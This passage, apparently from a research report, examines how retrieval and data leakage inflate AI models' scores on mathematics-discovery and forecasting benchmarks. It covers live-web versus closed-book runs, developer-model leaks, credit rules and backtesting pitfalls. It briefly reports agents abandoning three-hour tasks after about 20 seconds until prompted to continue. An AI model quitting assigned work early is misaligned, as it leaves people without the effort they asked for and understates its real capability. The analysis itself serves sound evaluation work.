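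An evaluator has to decide where on this spectrum discovery begins. Requiring a wholly new theory would be too strict. In July 2026 Epoch AI wrote that even the most impressive AI results so far had applied known techniques, but many good papers by people do the same. A requirement for "significant new ideas" is hard to apply because, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out, experts may need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. A more practical test is whether a complete solution existed anywhere the model could have seen it. The evaluator must still find out what the model could have seen.

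### The same problems with and without the web

Yao and colleagues tested how much access to published solutions helps. Their benchmark, OpenFrontiers-Bench, combines the 110 problems solved in 2026 with 90 that were still open when they compiled it, all stated in Lean. They chose a subset of 50, with 40 solved and 10 open problems, and gave it to seven AI agents (models that can run programs and work through a long task by themselves). Each agent tried every problem under three conditions:

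- **Closed-book:** the agent could not search for anything.
- **Frozen search:** it could search preprints, Wikipedia, an index of publications and a mathematics forum, but only for material public before 6 January 2026, which excluded the solutions.
- **Live web:** it could search today's internet, and the researchers logged every page it opened.

The researchers also removed clues from the problem files. They replaced the problems' names with codes, turned titles that revealed an answer into questions, and deleted comments that hinted at a method.

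To solve a problem, an agent had to submit a Lean proof, and for a yes-or-no question it also had to fill in the answer. A solution counted only if two programs independently accepted it: the researchers' own checker and Comparator, which FrontierMath Erdős also uses.

Some agents gave up almost at once. Left to itself, Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically stopped after about 20 seconds without search, although it had three hours. The researchers therefore ran everything a second time, telling agents that stopped early to continue until the time ran out or they were clearly stuck. These are the results of the second run on the 40 solved problems:

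| Model | Closed-book | Frozen search | Live web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 | 5 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

When agents could stop whenever they liked, they solved at most 3 problems closed-book and 15 with the live web.

Across both runs, agents with access to the live web produced 181 accepted solutions. For 167 of these, the agent had first opened a page that the researchers had identified as a source of the solution. For 34 of the 40 problems, somebody had already published a Lean proof that an agent could adapt. For example, a Google DeepMind system had solved Erdős problem 152, a question about sums of pairs of whole numbers, and its Lean proof had been public since April. Agents solved this problem in none of 28 attempts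 without the live web and in 11 of 14 attempts with it. In each successful attempt, the agent had first opened the problem's page or its discussion thread, which links to the proof.

Of the 53 successes without the live web, 44 were on the same three easy problems, all of which people had solved with short constructions. The researchers gave 21 of the 40 problems their highest rating for importance, and the agents solved only one of those without the live web, and only once. These results are strong evidence that a score obtained with the live web is a poor measure of research ability. They are weak evidence about the best models, because the tests didn't include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude Fable model and allowed only one three-hour attempt per condition.

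Three agents, all with live web access, also produced proofs that both checkers accepted for a problem the benchmark listed as open. Yao and colleagues report that no agent solved an open problem that lacked a published solution. So at least one "open" label was apparently out of date, even though the benchmark's makers had recently rechecked all 50 problems.

### When the developer's own model found the solution

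Evaluators often try to rule out retrieval by using only questions answered after a model's knowledge cutoff. That was reasonable when solutions came from people who published them, but many now come from AI developers. For 55 of the 110 solved problems in OpenFrontiers-Bench, the published solution credits an AI system with the key mathematics, and for 46 it credits an OpenAI model.

A developer has its model's solution before the public does, and could use it to train the next model. The next model's knowledge cutoff may cover only text collected from the web, in which case it wouldn't reveal this. Yao and colleagues therefore treat a model as having in effect seen any solution produced by another model from the same developer. For a model with a cutoff of 30 June, filtering by date leaves 32 of the 40 solved problems. Also excluding problems solved by the same developer's models leaves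 30 for Anthropic's models and 15 for OpenAI's.

The results don't show whether this kind of leak happened. GPT-6.1 Sol, working closed-book, solved 4 of the 15 problems that remained for it (27%) and 3 of the 25 excluded ones (12%). If it had learned the excluded solutions in training, its success rate on those problems should have been higher. But the comparison doesn't rule out a leak, because the 15 remaining problems include the three easy constructions.

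Private work could also reach a developer before anyone publishes it. Scientific American describes a dispute over credit for the Navier–Stokes prize problem. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck whether its model had been able to see his private prompts, and that Bubeck said no but wouldn't say whether the company had trained the model on user data. One side's account doesn't establish a leak, but an outside evaluator couldn't settle the matter from publication dates, because the prompts were never public.

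### Credit for people and for AI

Even when everyone agrees that a solution is new, an evaluator has to decide who made the discovery. Epoch AI faced this in August 2026 with a problem from its Open Problems collection. The task was to find a polynomial with rational coefficients whose roots have exactly the symmetries of the Mathieu group M23. M23 is one of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to no regular family of symmetry groups, and it was the only one with no known polynomial of this kind. Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* rated a solution as a "major advance".

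Xiaoyu Huang and five other mathematicians used AI to help prove the result in *The Mathieu group M23 is a Galois group over Q* (2026). According to the paper, they began the work at a workshop called "AI and Number Theory", where Anthropic gave participants three-month Claude subscriptions. One of the mathematicians said that the boundaries between the human and AI reasoning "are not clear". Another wrote that people had clearly made some of the most important decisions.

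On 11 August Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans. Its rule was to credit AI only if AI had unambiguously supplied the core ideas, and it judged this mainly from the solvers' own statements. The next day it credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, but said it would revise this if Claude's human collaborators turned out to have contributed significantly to the core ideas.

More mixed cases followed, and on 16 September Epoch AI added the label "human + AI" for solutions in which AI was instrumental but didn't work autonomously. It recommends counting these as AI solutions if an analysis allows only two categories. A mixed result would have counted as human in August but as AI in a two-way count in late September. A plot of the number of problems solved by AI over time should use one rule throughout, or the change of rule will look like a jump in ability.

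The new label is better, but it still depends on what people disclose. Yao and colleagues use similar categories and warn that a solution with no mention of AI may still have involved it. Of their 110 solutions, 36 credit people with the key mathematics and mention help from AI, and 19 mention no AI at all.

Autonomy and novelty also need separate labels. GPT-5 found most of the old Erdős papers without much human direction, but the solutions in them weren't new. The M23 polynomial is new regardless of how its six authors and Claude divided the work.

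Epoch AI's policy of retiring solved problems is the safest for a list of discoveries. But under it, a model that later finds the same Hadamard matrix without help gets no credit, even if it is as capable as the model that found it first.

### Forecasting events that have already happened

Researchers who test forecasts on past events have the same problem. In backtesting, they ask a model to answer as if from an earlier date, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* shows how easily the outcomes leak to the model.

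The way questions are selected can reveal their answers. One dataset contains questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" A "no" could be confirmed only in 2036, so if the question has already resolved, the answer must be "yes". The same asymmetry makes early results on unscheduled events lean towards "yes". At least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early in this way, and in another dataset at least 10% were trivial to answer given when they had resolved. Evaluators can prevent this by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

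Search results leak outcomes too. Websites update pages without changing the date on them, so a search limited to early 2024 can return a page that mentions a prize awarded that October. The ranking of correctly dated pages can also reveal later events. One search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, returned results featuring the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only after the COVID-19 pandemic began.

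Knowledge cutoffs aren't reliable either. GPT-4o normally responded that it had no information about anything after October 2023. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date for Joe Biden's 15 November meeting with Xi Jinping. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit.

A common check for leakage is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can't separate leakage from legitimate knowledge. They scored five leading models on ForecastBench questions that had all resolved after the models' cutoffs, so the outcomes could not have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. Training data is more informative about events soon after the cutoff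 than about events a year later, so a model can predict the earlier ones better without any leakage.

Even a small leak can greatly distort a model's score. Suppose a model would give an event a 40% chance without leaked information, and the event happens. Its Brier score would be 0.36. If a faint memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09. That drop is three-quarters of what the model would gain by knowing the answer outright. In general, leaked information that moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth removes a share w(2 − w) of the Brier score.

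Zhang and Stadie estimate the leak by adding a second model that hasn't seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the suspect model's average lead over the crowd is 0.06 larger before its cutoff than after, and the clean model's lead is 0.04 larger in the earlier period than in the later one. The estimated leak is the difference, 0.02. This works only if legitimate knowledge fades equally fast in both models. A second method looks for a sudden change in accuracy at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. They found one sign of leakage among frontier models, and no significant leakage in five others that had looked suspicious in the simple comparison.

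Evaluators of mathematical discovery could borrow both methods, but they would need many more problems. In the OpenFrontiers subset, only eight of the 40 solutions date from before a 30 June cutoff, which is too few to detect a sudden change unless it is very large.

### What each remedy costs

None of the usual remedies blocks every route by which an answer can reach a model.

| Remedy | What can still leak | Main cost |
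|---|---|---|
| Keep only questions answered after the cutoff | Solutions from the developer's own models, later training data, web searches | Few questions remain for new models |
| Closed-book runs | Anything the model learned in training | The model can't consult the literature, as a researcher would |
| Frozen search | Anything learned in training, misdated pages, telling search rankings | Building and checking the archive |
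| Unresolved questions only | Old solutions that nobody has noticed | Scores near zero, slow or difficult grading, problems that expire |

Filtering by date is the easiest remedy, but it works worst for the models people most want to test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came out on 10 September without a published training cutoff, so Yao and colleagues used its release date instead. That left only 5 of the 40 solved problems, so each one changed the score by 20 percentage points. Using the release date is still sensible when a cutoff is missing or doubtful, because a model with fixed weights can't have learned anything after its release.

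Working closed-book seems to hurt agents' results less than one might expect. Across both OpenFrontiers runs, the agents succeeded 28 times closed-book and 25 times with frozen search, so access to the older literature didn't help them. OEIS Open found much the same. Stronger models may make better use of the literature, in which case working closed-book would start to lower their results.

A stricter closed-book test would also keep the relevant mathematics out of training. *From Solvers to Research* describes a proposal by the number theorist Peter Sarnak to give a theorem prover only the elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture, which was settled long ago, and withhold outside data and theory. Success would be excellent evidence of discovery. But somebody would have to train a system without most of modern mathematics, and the result would be weak evidence about the models people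 use.

Frozen search takes the most upkeep. Yao and colleagues had to recheck each search result against the pre-January version of the page, and they left some preprint records out of the publications index because those records might have included later abstracts. Forecasting researchers can avoid search rankings that hint at the answer by using a simple word-matching search or an older search model, though both find less.

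Using only unresolved questions gives the best evidence of discovery. Problem 333 shows that this method isn't perfect, so someone should search the literature again after every apparent success and publish the date of the search. Forecasts also can't be scored until the outcome is known, and unsolved mathematics problems may be too hard to distinguish most models.

An evaluator can also measure retrieval instead of trying to prevent it, by running the same model on the same solved problems with and without the web. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the difference was 20 solved problems out of 40. This method requires a second set of runs and doesn't detect answers the model remembered from training, but it does show that the model's 27 successes can't all be counted as discoveries.
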